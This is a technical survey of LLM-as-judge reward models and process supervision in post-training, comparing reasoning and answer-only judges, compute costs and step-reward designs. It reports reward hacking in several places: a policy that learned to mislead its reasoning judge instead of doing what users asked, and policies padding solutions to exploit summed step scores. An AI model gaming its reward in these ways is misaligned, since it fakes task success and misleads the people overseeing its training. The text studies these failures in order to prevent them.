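A judge reads the prompt with either one response, which it scores, or two, which it compares. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained judges to give a score from 0 to 9. Whole numbers would produce many ties, so the reward is the judge's expected score:

reward = sum of x × p(x),

where p(x) is the probability that the judge gives to the score x. If a judge puts 60 per cent on 7, 30 per cent on 8 and 10 per cent on 6, the reward is 7.2. When a judge compares responses instead, the reward can be the share of the other responses in the group that a response beats.

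An answer-only judge gives its verdict immediately, while a reasoning judge writes out an argument first. The reasoning judge in *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) first classifies the task. For mathematics, code and similar tasks, it solves the problem and compares both responses with its own solution. For chat, it writes a weighted list of criteria and applies them.

In one example, a user asked for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. RM-R1 gave accuracy a weight of 40 per cent and chose the shorter list, because the longer one included some symptoms that are not typical of the disease. A version of RM-R1 trained without examples of good reasoning left accuracy out of its criteria and chose the longer list.

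### Training a judge with and without reasoning

An answer-only judge is simple to train because the preference data already contain the right verdicts for it to reproduce. The data don't contain reasoning, so a reasoning judge has to learn that another way. It can imitate reasoning written by a stronger model (distillation), or write its own and get a reward when its verdict is right (reinforcement learning).

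RM-R1 trains its judge with both distillation and reinforcement learning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the reasoning for about 8,700 pairs, and OpenAI's o3 corrected the roughly one quarter that reached the wrong verdict. After distillation, the judge trained with GRPO on 64,000 pairs, with a reward of 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. Reinforcement learning alone raised a 32-billion-parameter judge from 85.8 to 89.5 on RewardBench. Adding distillation and instructions about criteria and task types raised it to 91.4.

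Distillation does not always help this much. When Raychev and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter judge of creative writing, distillation raised its accuracy only from 60.0 to 64.7 per cent, while GRPO raised it to 83.2. The distilled reasoning came from a general 32B model, whose judgments may not have matched the preferences in the labels.

A judge rewarded only for its verdict can reach the right one for a bad reason. That reason may fail on responses unlike those in the training data, and a policy produces such responses as it changes.

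### Size, reasoning length and votes

The table gives average scores on RewardBench and two other tests of reward models, RM-Bench and RMB.

| Reward model | Type | Parameters | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1, based on Qwen2.5 | Reasoning | 7B | 73.9 |
| RM-R1, based on Qwen2.5 | Reasoning | 14B | 77.8 |
| RM-R1, based on Qwen2.5 | Reasoning | 32B | 81.2 |
| Skywork's earlier model, based on Llama 3.1 | Scalar | 8B | 77.5 |
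| INF-ORM, based on Llama 3.1 | Scalar | 70B | 78.8 |

RM-R1 improved steadily with size, but its 7B version did worse than a scalar reward model of about the same size. Its 32B version beat a 70B scalar model. Skywork-Reward-V2 also beat that 70B model with only 3B parameters, though on a different set of tests.

Chen and colleagues also made a fairer comparison by training the same 32B model on the same data with and without reasoning. Reasoning added 3.8 points to the answer-only version's average of 77.4. The gain was only 0.5 points on RewardBench, but 3.7 on RM-Bench, which tests for subtle errors, and 7.1 on RMB, which covers a wide range of helpfulness and safety scenarios.

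Longer reasoning also helped. A 14B judge scored higher as its output limit rose from 512 to 8,192 tokens. The judge started from a model that already reasoned at length, so the tighter limits may have hurt it more than they would hurt a judge designed to reason briefly.

DeepSeek-GRM, a family of judges from DeepSeek, judges the same responses several times in parallel. Each time, the judge writes its own principles for the prompt and a critique of the responses. A vote guided by a second reward model then combines the scores. Its developers found that accuracy improved with more judgements. Chen and colleagues list the 27B version at 86.0 on RewardBench and 69.0 on RMB, compared with 91.4 and 73.0 for their own 32B judge.

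Taking a majority vote over several verdicts from one judge helps less than it would if the judge's errors were independent, because the verdicts share its biases. If a judge is right 80 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of five verdicts is right 94 per cent of the time. Raychev and colleagues got only modest gains from 5 and 16 votes, which suggests that their judges mostly repeated the same mistakes. When they trained policies, they used a single verdict for each ordering of a pair.

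Almost all of this evidence measures how well a judge labels a fixed set of responses, not how good a policy it trains.

### The more accurate judges trained weaker policies

Raychev and colleagues tested both kinds of judge in training, using short stories. They took pairs of Reddit stories written for the same prompt and treated the story with more votes in each pair as better. They fine-tuned a 32B model on 21,000 pairs to serve as the gold judge, which agreed with the votes on 79 per cent of new pairs. The gold judge then labelled about 21,800 pairs for training smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Each size had an answer-only version, which learned to copy the labels, and a reasoning version, which was trained with GRPO.

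The policies had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters and were trained with online direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a policy on pairs of responses, making the preferred response more likely and the other less likely, relative to a frozen reference model. The online version samples new pairs from the current policy throughout training. The judge compared each pair twice, once in each order, and the pair was not used for training if the two verdicts cancelled out.

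The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, but the answer-only judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched settings. The table shows the answer-only policy's lead in Elo points, the scale used for chess ratings, with each policy measured at its best. A lead of 100 points means the gold judge prefers that policy in about 64 per cent of comparisons.

| Policy | Judge | Lead of the answer-only judge's policy | 95 per cent interval |
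|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

Five of the eight leads are clearly above zero. The intervals come from resampling the gold judge's comparisons, so they don't account for differences between training runs. Each setting had only one run per kind of judge. The average lead of 126 points corresponds to winning about two comparisons in three. The answer-only policies also held their gains better, losing an average of 60 points between their peak and the end of training, compared with 130 for the others.

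A second experiment kept the judge's size and format fixed, training a separate policy with each of several checkpoints of a 4B reasoning judge. The judge's accuracy rose from 79.2 per cent after 250 steps to 82.3 per cent after 300, but the 250-step checkpoint produced the better policy. A team that keeps only the most accurate checkpoint may therefore discard a more useful one.

Accuracy can mislead in this way because it counts every error equally. Two judges with the same accuracy can be wrong about different pairs, and so train the policy toward different behavior. Raychev and colleagues suggest this explanation but could not measure it.

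Reasoning did help when the judge had not been trained for the task. With untrained 4B judges, the policy's gold rating peaked at 542 with reasoning and 476 without. Training the judges raised both peaks but reversed the order, to 803 with reasoning and 961 without. The policy with the trained reasoning judge then overoptimised. Between steps 320 and 460, its rating from that judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501, below that of the policy with the untrained reasoning judge.

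### Larger judges or larger policies?

Larger judges helped even when they were bigger than the policy. A 4B policy peaked at 1,488 points with a 4B answer-only judge, 1,549 with an 8B one and 1,719 with a 14B one. (These ratings come from a separate set of comparisons, so they can't be compared with the ones for untrained judges.) Larger reasoning judges also helped, but less consistently, with the policy peaking at 1,507 with an 8B judge and 1,451 with a 14B one.

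A formula fitted to all 16 runs gives a rough comparison between enlarging the judge and enlarging the policy. With answer-only judges, doubling the judge's size was associated with a gain of 136 points, and doubling the policy's size with a gain of 176. With reasoning judges, the gains were 116 and 119 points, respectively. These estimates are based on too few runs to guide a budget far outside the sizes tested.

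Two of the best runs with answer-only judges use the same amount of compute. By the earlier operation counts, a pair of 1,000-token responses takes about 192 trillion operations with either a 4B policy and a 14B judge or an 8B policy and a 4B judge, counting the judge's two readings of the pair. Averaged over each run's five best checkpoints, the 4B policy scored 1,630 and the 8B policy scored 1,645. The quality was almost equal, but the 4B policy needs half as much compute every time someone uses it, which favours the run with the larger judge.

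Larger policies also peaked earlier when trained with a reasoning judge. With a 4B reasoning judge, the 8B policy peaked around step 130 and the 4B policy around step 320, while the two smaller policies were still near their best at the end. Stronger policies may find a judge's weaknesses sooner. With the answer-only judge, the 8B policy peaked at step 450, close to the end of the run.

### How far to trust the ranking

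The gold judge that ranked the policies was an answer-only Qwen3 model, and all the other judges and policies also came from the Qwen3 family. The answer-only judges may have won partly because they shared the gold judge's preferences, including any that human readers would reject.

Raychev and colleagues checked this with another judge, a 235B Qwen3 model given different instructions, which compared the best stories from both kinds of policy. It preferred the answer-only stories in 17 of 40 cases in the setting with 4B judges and 25 of 40 in the setting with 14B judges, or 42 of 80 overall. The researchers call this check inconclusive, and no people rated the stories.

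The stories also got high ratings despite their lack of variety. With a 4B policy and a 4B answer-only judge, 94 per cent of the best checkpoint's stories had the same opening line. A judge that sees two stories at a time cannot detect this repetition, which a person would notice after reading ten.

The judges also differed in how they were trained. The answer-only judges learned to copy labels, while the reasoning judges were trained with GRPO, so the experiment can't show that the reasoning itself caused the damage.

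### When reasoning judges won

Liu and colleagues, from Meta and Yale, got the opposite result on general requests. Their gold judge was OpenAI's open reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, and they used its scores to train Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They trained the reasoning judges first to imitate the gold judge's reasoning and then with reinforcement learning. They used GRPO to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters against these judges, sampling eight responses per prompt.

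With answer-only judges, every policy overoptimised, so its gold score peaked and then fell. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the decline, but even the 14B judge did not prevent it, and neither did a KL penalty. With 4B and 8B reasoning judges, the gold score kept rising, slowly at first and then quickly after 700 to 1,000 steps.

The responses were not actually better. The researchers read more than 100 responses from one policy and found that it had learned to mislead the judge instead of doing what the user asked. The same trick worked on other judges. This 8B policy scored 89.6 per cent on the creative-writing part of ArenaHard with GPT-4.1 as the judge, higher than several leading models of 2025. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to catch the trick did not work.

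Agreement with the gold judge did not explain which judges produced policies that overoptimised. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, a 14B answer-only judge with a list of criteria for each prompt scored 89.7, slightly above the 8B reasoning judge's 89.3, but the policies trained with it still overoptimised. A 4B reasoning judge trained without the imitation stage scored 85.1, less than a point below the full version, and its policies also overoptimised.

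That last result may help reconcile the two studies. Raychev and colleagues also trained their reasoning judges with reinforcement learning alone, so those judges may have had the same weakness. The winning judges in each study also had the same format as the gold judge. Perhaps a policy gets the highest gold score when the judge used to train it makes the same mistakes as the gold judge. Neither study tested this, but it would explain both rankings even if neither format is better for human readers.

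### What a verdict costs

The table combines the results of Liu and colleagues with the number of operations needed to judge one 1,000-token response, leaving out the prompt.

| Judge | Tokens of reasoning | Operations (trillions) | Agreement with the gold judge | Policy's gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, answer-only | 0 | 28 | 87.8 | Rose, then fell sharply |
| 8B, low effort | 43 | 17 | 79.9 | Worse overoptimisation than with medium effort |
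| 8B, medium effort | 200 | 19 | 86.0 | Better, but below high effort on average |
| 8B, high effort | 982 | 32 | 89.3 | Kept rising, with misleading responses |

Going from low to high effort nearly doubles the reasoning judge's computation, bringing it close to that of the 14B answer-only judge. The difference in time is much larger because the judge generates its 982 tokens one after another. Liu and colleagues gave the reasoning judge its own 32 GPUs, as many as the policy had, and a 1,200-step run took about 120 hours.

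A team can avoid much of the delay by generating and scoring at the same time. Chen and colleagues suggest having the policy write the next batch while the judge scores the current one, so the policy starts each batch before it has learned from the previous one.

Comparing responses in pairs takes even more compute. A group of eight has 28 pairs, so comparing them all takes 28 verdicts instead of eight scores. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, training with comparisons took about six times as long on the same hardware. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a method that needs fewer verdicts for groups of 16. The responses are arranged in a ring and the judge compares each one only with its two neighbours, which takes 16 verdicts instead of 120. Each response appears once in first place and once in second, which cancels any preference for one position, but two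 comparisons give only a coarse measure of quality.

For open-ended tasks, these drawbacks are a reason to start with a judge trained on the task to give only a verdict, and to spend extra compute on making it larger before having it reason. Reasoning is more likely to be worthwhile when the judge can work out the right answer itself, as in mathematics without a checker, or when a team has no labels to train a judge with. With either kind of judge, people should read samples from several checkpoints.

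## When does process supervision repay its cost?

Even a judge that reasons for a thousand tokens gives each response a single reward. If a ten-step proof goes wrong at step seven, a low reward discourages all ten steps, including the six good ones. Process supervision scores each step, so training can keep the first six and discourage the seventh.

Labels for training a process reward model are expensive. Step scores have clearly helped teams choose among finished answers. There is less evidence that they improve the policy, and nearly all of that evidence comes from mathematics problems whose final answers a program can check.

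### Two ways to label a step

The best-known human labels are in PRM800K, which Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2023 with *Let's Verify Step by Step*. It contains about 800,000 labels, each marking a step as good, neutral or bad, on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 mathematics problems. Labellers were accepted if they agreed with reference labels more than 75 per cent of the time, so Pisano and Navigli (2026) warn in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* that up to a quarter of the labels may be wrong.

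Math-Shepherd, a 2024 dataset, instead labels each step by sampling continuations from it and measuring how often they reach the right answer. With eight continuations per step, a ten-step solution needs 80 partial generations.

The continuations get shorter towards the end of the solution. If each step has 100 tokens, the 80 continuations add up to about 36,000 tokens, the length of 36 complete solutions. A 9B model needs about 650 trillion operations to write them, six times what GRPO needs to generate, score and learn from one response in the earlier worked example. Labelling 100,000 solutions would take as much compute as about 1,200 GRPO training steps with 128 prompts and four responses per prompt.

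A team that only wants to find the first bad step can do less sampling by testing the middle of the solution and then repeatedly halving the range. It would sample from about four steps (32 continuations) instead of ten.

A trained process reward model can score a response with no more compute than an outcome reward model of the same size. Each step's score depends only on the text up to that point, so one pass over the response can produce all the scores. Some designs need several passes or a tree search, which *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* lists among the reasons that process rewards can take much more compute.

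### Why a sampled label can be wrong

Sampling continuations from a step tests whether a model can still reach the right answer, which is different from whether the step is correct. In a hard problem, the model might succeed only one time in ten from a correct step. If we sample eight continuations, all of them fail 43 per cent of the time, and the step then looks bad. The model might also succeed one time in ten from an incorrect step, because it notices the mistake or guesses well. At least one of eight continuations then succeeds 57 per cent of the time, and a rule that accepts any success marks the step as good. No number of continuations can tell the two steps apart, because the model has the same chance of success from each.

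The label also depends on which model writes the continuations. If a stronger model finishes the hard problem half the time, the correct step is almost never labelled wrong. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, found that, for this reason, sampling rewarded some incorrect steps and penalised some correct ones.

Process reward models trained on sampled step labels can do much worse on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for two process reward models built on the same 7B mathematics model. The one trained on PRM800K averaged 56.5, and the one trained on Math-Shepherd averaged 28.9. Their scores were close on school word problems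 (68.2 and 62.5) but far apart on the hardest set (44.3 and 7.7). Math-Shepherd's sampled labels are probably unreliable on hard problems because few continuations succeed from any step.

### What the early comparisons measured

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first broad comparison of process and outcome supervision in 2022, in *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback*. They trained models on GSM8K and measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a right answer contained a reasoning error. Supervising only the outcome gave similar final-answer accuracy with fewer labels, but the two methods differed in reasoning errors. Their best results cut the share of right answers with a reasoning error to 3.4 per cent, from a previous best of 14.0 per cent.

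Using reward models trained on final answers also reduced reasoning errors, without step labels. These models had partly learned to recognise good steps. Simply checking whether the final answer was right did not reduce reasoning errors.

Lightman and colleagues tested how well a process reward model could choose among sampled solutions. The model estimated the probability that each step was correct, and they multiplied these probabilities to score the solution. A solution with ten steps at 0.95 scores 0.60, and lowering one step to 0.2 reduces the score to 0.13. They sampled 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems and kept the one with the highest score. The process reward model picked a correct answer for 78.2 per cent of the problems, compared with 72.4 per cent for an outcome reward model and 69.6 per cent for a majority vote.

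The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so the gap was not entirely due to the step labels. A smaller experiment with matched data also favoured process supervision. But Lightman and colleagues did not train a policy with either reward model, and, as with scalar reward models, how well a model selects solutions is weak evidence of how well it would train a policy. *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports results for selection and RLHF separately, with a gain of just over 1 per cent in RLHF.

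### How a policy exploits step scores

Reinforcement learning usually adds up rewards over time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the process reward for a response with K steps as

R = sum of γ^(K − k) × r_k,

where r_k, between 0 and 1, is the estimated chance of success after step k, and γ is a discount that gives earlier steps less weight. Every r_k is at least zero, so another step never costs the policy much and usually earns it something. A policy can therefore raise its reward by padding a solution with easy, correct and useless steps.

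The table compares ways of combining the scores for three solutions, without a discount. Progress is the change in the estimated chance of success, which is 0.5 before the first step.

| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Average | Minimum | Total progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and right | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.90 | 0.9 | +0.4 |
| Right after a corrected slip | 0.9, 0.3, 0.9 | 2.1 | 0.70 | 0.3 | +0.4 |
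| Padded and wrong | 0.9 eight times, then 0.2 | 7.4 | 0.82 | 0.2 | −0.3 |

The sum ranks the padded wrong solution first by a wide margin. Discounting shrinks its lead but doesn't remove the incentive to pad. The average ranks the best solution first but still places the padded one above the one that corrected its slip, because eight easy steps dilute one bad step.

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) identifies summing step scores as the main cause of exploitation when process reward models train policies. It replaces the sum with the minimum. Padding can't raise the minimum, so the policy has to fix its weakest step. But the minimum ignores every other score, and *PRPO* (2026) criticizes this loss of information. In the table, the minimum also penalizes a solution that ends well for a mistake it has already corrected.

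Rewarding progress avoids both problems. Step k receives a reward of V_k − V_(k−1), where V_k is the estimated chance of success after step k, so a step that leaves the estimate unchanged receives nothing. The intermediate values cancel when the rewards are summed over the whole response, leaving V_K − V_0. If the checker's result replaces the final estimate V_K, the total is the ordinary outcome reward minus V_0, which is constant for a given prompt, and the step scores affect only how credit is divided among the steps.

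The survey *Towards Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes Process Advantage Verifiers, which score progress in this way. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* does so without step labels. It trains a model to estimate how likely a partial solution is to end in a right answer, then compares the estimates before and after each token.

Training on step scores alone can cause trouble even when the scores are accurate. GRPO compares rewards with their average, so if three correct steps score 0.99, 0.95 and 0.91, the third gets a negative advantage. *PRPO* reports that process-only training can collapse, and warns that with relative advantages it is unsafe even if the step rewards are perfect. *PRPO* instead adds the advantage of the final outcome to each step's advantage. If the outcome's advantage is 1, step advantages of 0.2, 0 and −0.2 become 1.2, 1 and 0.8, so training reinforces every step of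 a correct solution, and the better steps more strongly.

Adding a right-or-wrong reward to the step scores does not fully prevent the model from exploiting them either. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) investigates the exploitation that arises when a learned reward is combined with a right-or-wrong reward.

### Keeping the final answer in charge

A process reward model often gives a high score to a fluent but wrong solution. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) describes a problem with four unknowns in which the policy assumed that all four were equal and got 3/4 instead of (1 + √5)/4. Each step followed sensibly from the last, and the reward model gave the solution 0.736.

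Their method, PROGRS, subtracts the average score of the wrong responses in the group from each wrong response. In the example the average was 0.643, so the bonus fell from 0.736 to 0.093. Right responses keep their full score. The advantage is then

outcome advantage + λ × adjusted process score,

where λ sets the weight of the process score. When every response in a group is wrong, the outcome advantage is zero for all of them, but the process scores still favour the better attempts.

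Rezaei Ravari and colleagues argue that subtracting the average score leaves the average update unchanged and only reduces noise. Their argument relies on an identity that holds for a sum over all responses. When the sum covers only the wrong ones, the average gradient points towards making wrong answers more likely. The subtraction removes that push, which explains the benefit better than reduced noise does.

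They trained a 1.5B policy on hard MATH problems with a frozen 7B process reward model and compared it with outcome-only training. The table adds an estimate of the arithmetic per prompt, assuming 1,000-token responses, no reference model and one scoring pass per response.

| Reward | Responses per prompt | Operations (trillions) | MATH-500 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 8 | 96 | 68.4 | 30.7 |
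| Outcome only | 16 | 192 | 69.7 | 31.5 |
| PROGRS | 4 | 104 | 74.1 | 34.4 |
| PROGRS | 8 | 208 | 74.9 | 35.6 |
| PROGRS without the subtraction | 8 | 208 | 67.8 | 32.2 |

With roughly equal compute, the step scores raised the average score by about four points. Removing the subtraction eliminated most of that gain and dropped the MATH-500 score below the outcome-only result. PROGRS also penalizes solutions whose step scores jump up and down, and removing this penalty reduced the average by about as much.

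The estimate assumes that a single forward pass scores every step in a response. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues counted only responses and tokens in their efficiency analysis, and they warn that scoring adds a forward pass at each reasoning step. With 15 separate passes over increasingly long prefixes, training with four responses would need nearly five times the arithmetic in the table. They also show that a single pass gives nearly identical scores, so a team should check that its software uses one.

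Other ways of using the same process reward model did worse. With four responses per prompt, rewarding each step directly gave 65.7 on MATH-500, and discarding responses with unsteady step scores before the update gave 63.0.

The advantage also disappeared with a larger policy of 7 billion parameters. PROGRS with eight responses averaged 42.1 on the six tests, while the stronger of the two outcome-only runs averaged 42.6. PROGRS still scored higher on three of the tests, including MATH-500, but scored nine points lower on the 2023 AMC. A process reward model probably helps less when the policy is the same size as the reward model.

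### What happens on a fixed budget?

Wilhelm and Kao compared rewards ranging from a right-or-wrong check to the scores of a 7B process reward model, and included that model's compute in the fixed budget. They trained a 3B policy with GRPO, using two responses per prompt and LoRA, which updates a small set of added parameters.

In the best runs, updating the policy took about 72 per cent of the compute with rule-based rewards and about 44 per cent with the process reward model. Generating 1,000 tokens takes the policy 6 trillion operations, and scoring them takes the reward model another 14 trillion. Adding this scoring to the rule-based runs should lower the share used for updates by almost exactly the observed amount. The same compute budget then produces about 40 per cent fewer responses.

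| Reward | Accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500 | Best process-quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 70.8 | not measured |
| Partial credit from rules | 70.2 | 0.780 |
| Right or wrong plus a cheap imitation of step scores | 70.8 | 0.767 |
| 7B process reward model | 71.4 | 0.761 |

The process reward model scored 0.6 points higher than the right-or-wrong check. That is three more right answers on a 500-question test, far less than the sampling error. The reasoning did not improve either. A shared judge of process quality gave a higher rating to the policy trained on partial credit from rules.

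The clearest accuracy gain comes from a much smaller model whose step rewards took almost no compute. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a 0.5B policy on GSM8K, whose problems come with worked solutions. A program compared the policy's calculations with the reference steps and gave a reward based on the share that matched. The table gives accuracy on the full test set and the number of valid reasoning traces in a sample of 45.

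| Reward | Accuracy | Valid traces out of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 53.8 | 18 |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.3 | not measured |
| 50% process, 50% outcome | 57.4 | not measured |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1 | 27 |
| Process only | 63.7 | 10 |

Process-only training was ten points more accurate than outcome-only training with the same number of sampled responses. But it also produced the fewest valid traces and, despite a penalty on excessive length, the longest solutions, with repeated steps and contradictions. The paper's abstract reports that reasoning improved, but its table contradicts this. Adding a small weight on the final answer restored the quality of the reasoning and reduced accuracy by less than three points.

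Each reward had only one training run, so the exact gaps are uncertain, and the weak result at 10 per cent process may be chance. The method also needs a reference solution that the policy can be expected to follow. Harder problems have many valid routes, and rewarding a match to one would penalise the rest.

### DeepSeek's reasons for leaving step rewards out

DeepSeek trained R1's reasoning with rewards for the final answer and the format. It had also tried process reward models, but listed them among its unsuccessful attempts and gave three reasons. First, outside a few tasks, it is hard to define a step. Second, it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct, because automatic labels were unsatisfactory and human labels don't scale. Third, the model being trained can learn to exploit a learned process reward model, and retraining the reward model takes more compute and complicates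 the pipeline. DeepSeek found process reward models good at reranking finished answers, but their benefit in large-scale training was too small to justify the overhead.

Later work answers some of these objections better than others. Minimum scores, progress rewards and PROGRS's subtraction make process rewards harder to exploit. Several methods assign credit to individual tokens, so nobody has to define a step. Labels for mathematics have become much cheaper to produce. The objection about overhead remains the strongest, because the one comparison that counted the process reward model's compute in the budget found almost no gain. Nobody has published a matched test at close to R1's scale.

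### Step-level credit without step labels

A team can get token-level rewards from a reward model that has only ever seen right-or-wrong labels. PRIME, a method from 2025 that Pisano and Navigli count among the ways to avoid step annotation, uses a language model as its reward model and defines the score of a response as

β × log(probability under the reward model / probability under a reference model).

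The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. If β is 0.05 and the reward model assigns a token three times the probability that the reference model does, the token's reward is 0.05 × ln 3, or about 0.055. Training the reward model requires only final-answer labels, which the checker supplies for the policy's own responses, so the reward model can keep learning as the policy changes.

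PRIME raised the average score of a 7B mathematics model by 15.1 per cent over its fine-tuned starting point, but that is the gain from all of the reinforcement learning, not just the token rewards. Implicit scores are poor at finding mistakes. For example, a reward model from the same team, trained on outcome labels alone, scored 34.5 on ProcessBench.

Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *PRL*, take step-level credit from the KL penalty instead. Standard GRPO code penalises each token for its own drift from the reference model. But an early token also determines what the policy writes next, and so how far later tokens drift. In the revised version of the work, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), each token gets

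response's advantage − β × (sum of log ratios from this token to the end),

where each log ratio compares the token's probability under the policy and the reference model. Suppose a response has an advantage of 1.4 and β is 0.1. An early token followed by log ratios that add up to 3 gets 1.1, while a late one with only 0.5 to come gets 1.35. Training already computes these probabilities, so the method needs no extra model passes.

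Yao and colleagues tested three base models on six mathematics benchmarks, using a checker to provide the reward. These are the average shares of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts.

| Policy | GRPO without KL | GRPO with the usual KL penalty | Future-KL method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 49.5 | 50.9 | 52.2 |
| 4B | 59.1 | 68.3 | 66.6 |
| 30B, 3B active | 64.6 | 61.8 | 72.6 |

The gain at 30B is large, though the usual penalty did better at 4B. The method distributes the penalty for drifting more accurately, which is useful in long responses, but it does not evaluate whether a step is right or give the policy any new information about mathematics.

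Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove that ordinary GRPO already assigns step-level rewards. When several responses in a group begin with the same words, the update to those words depends on the average reward of all the responses that share them. That average is the same estimate Math-Shepherd makes by sampling continuations. The proof assumes one update per batch and a loss that weights all tokens equally. In training runs on a 1.5B model, only 12 of 6,700 groups of six responses had no shared opening.

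The hidden rewards have a flaw. Suppose six responses earn 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0, 0 and 0.5, and the third, fourth and fifth share an opening. Those three average 0.33, below the group's 0.42, so the update lowers the probability of the best response's opening three times, once for each response that shares it. Sullivan and Koller divide the update for each token by the number of responses that share it. This raised the average on five mathematics tests from 48.4 to 55.8 for a 1.5B Qwen model trained without a KL penalty, and from 53.9 to 57.4 with one. For a 1B Llama model, it helped in one setting and hurt slightly in the other. The correction adds only seconds to a training run, so it is worth trying before a team pays for step labels.

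The paper suggests its results call into question the need to adapt GRPO for step-level rewards. The proof doesn't settle that, because it describes the same update in different terms. GRPO still gives no separate score to a mistake in a part of the solution that only one response contains, but a process reward model could.

### Learning to find errors from final answers

Fan and colleagues found a way to train a process reward model with far fewer resources. In their method, TIPS, a language model reads a solution, reasons about it, labels every step, and then labels the final answer right or wrong. GRPO rewards the model only for getting that last label right. Checking the steps helps it do so, which means that training reinforces this checking and improves the step labels as a side effect.

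The table compares process reward models built on the same 4B Qwen3 model by their ProcessBench scores.

| Training | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|
| None, prompting only | 63.8 |
| Step labels from sampled continuations | 61.7 |
| 197,000 outcome labels, implicit step scores | 41.5 |
| 3,200 outcome labels, TIPS | 77.7 |

Starting from a version of the model that reasons at length, TIPS raised the score from 60.3 to 85.2. A 72B process reward model trained with sampled labels and labels from a stronger model scored 78.3. In another comparison, training added 13.9 points when the model wrote out its reasoning, but only 0.7 when it had to output labels directly.

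Fan and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation, which says that the reasoning must contain at least

(uncertainty about the outcome) − (uncertainty due to wrong verdicts) − (uncertainty left once the steps are known)

bits of information about the steps. If right and wrong solutions are equally common and look alike at first, the first term is one bit. With a 10 per cent error rate the second is 0.47, and in mathematics the third is close to zero, which leaves 0.53 bits. That is a real constraint but a weak one. It can never exceed one bit, while saying which of ten steps went wrong first, or that none did, can take about 3.5. The theory therefore explains why the reasoning must reflect the steps at all, and the skill at locating errors has to come largely from the starting model.

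With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the verdicts kept improving while the step labels peaked early and then got worse, which suggests that the model had found a shortcut. On tasks where an agent uses tools, TIPS improved detection of the first error by only 2.5 to 5.4 points, because an agent can fail by leaving something out even when every step it takes is correct.

Better error-finding also did little for Best-of-8 selection. The model that gained 25 points on ProcessBench improved only from 72.8 to 73.3, while perfect selection would have scored 78.1. The main experiments did not use TIPS to train a policy. TIPS would be slow for that, since the 4B model wrote about 1,800 tokens for each solution it judged. But it could label a dataset once, and those labels could train a faster model that outputs only step scores.

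### Which tasks justify the expense?

The theoretical case for process supervision is strongest when the policy almost never succeeds. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) considers a task with N steps and k options at each. In the worst case, the number of reward queries needed grows as k^N for a learner that sees only the outcome, but as N × k for one that sees process rewards. With ten steps and four options, k^N is about a million and N × k is 40. The paper also finds that learning from process rewards requires much less of the starting model.

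Few teams start from the worst case, a policy that picks at random. A policy that gets each of ten steps right 80 per cent of the time solves the task about one time in nine, so a group of 16 attempts will usually include a success. At 50 per cent per step, it succeeds about once in a thousand attempts, and 98 per cent of groups contain no success. Outcome rewards give it almost no training signal in that case. Step scores can still guide it, but the process reward model's mistakes matter most here because the final answer does not correct them. Starting with easier problems may solve this with fewer resources.

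Process rewards suit long tasks with tools, because an outcome reward gives only one score for many actions. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) trained data analysis agents with and without process rewards. With them, accuracy reached 78.7 per cent on DABench and 64.8 per cent on TableBench, higher than with outcome-only training. After 200 training steps, the outcome-only policy had become much less varied and its reward had stopped rising, while the other policy kept improving. Only training with process rewards increased the number of tasks solved within three attempts.

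A team may also need the reasoning steps themselves to be correct, for example in a tutoring system whose users read every line. Uesato and colleagues' results support paying for step feedback in that case, even if final answers don't improve. The later experiments show that step feedback doesn't always improve the reasoning, so the team should have people check a sample of the steps before and after training.

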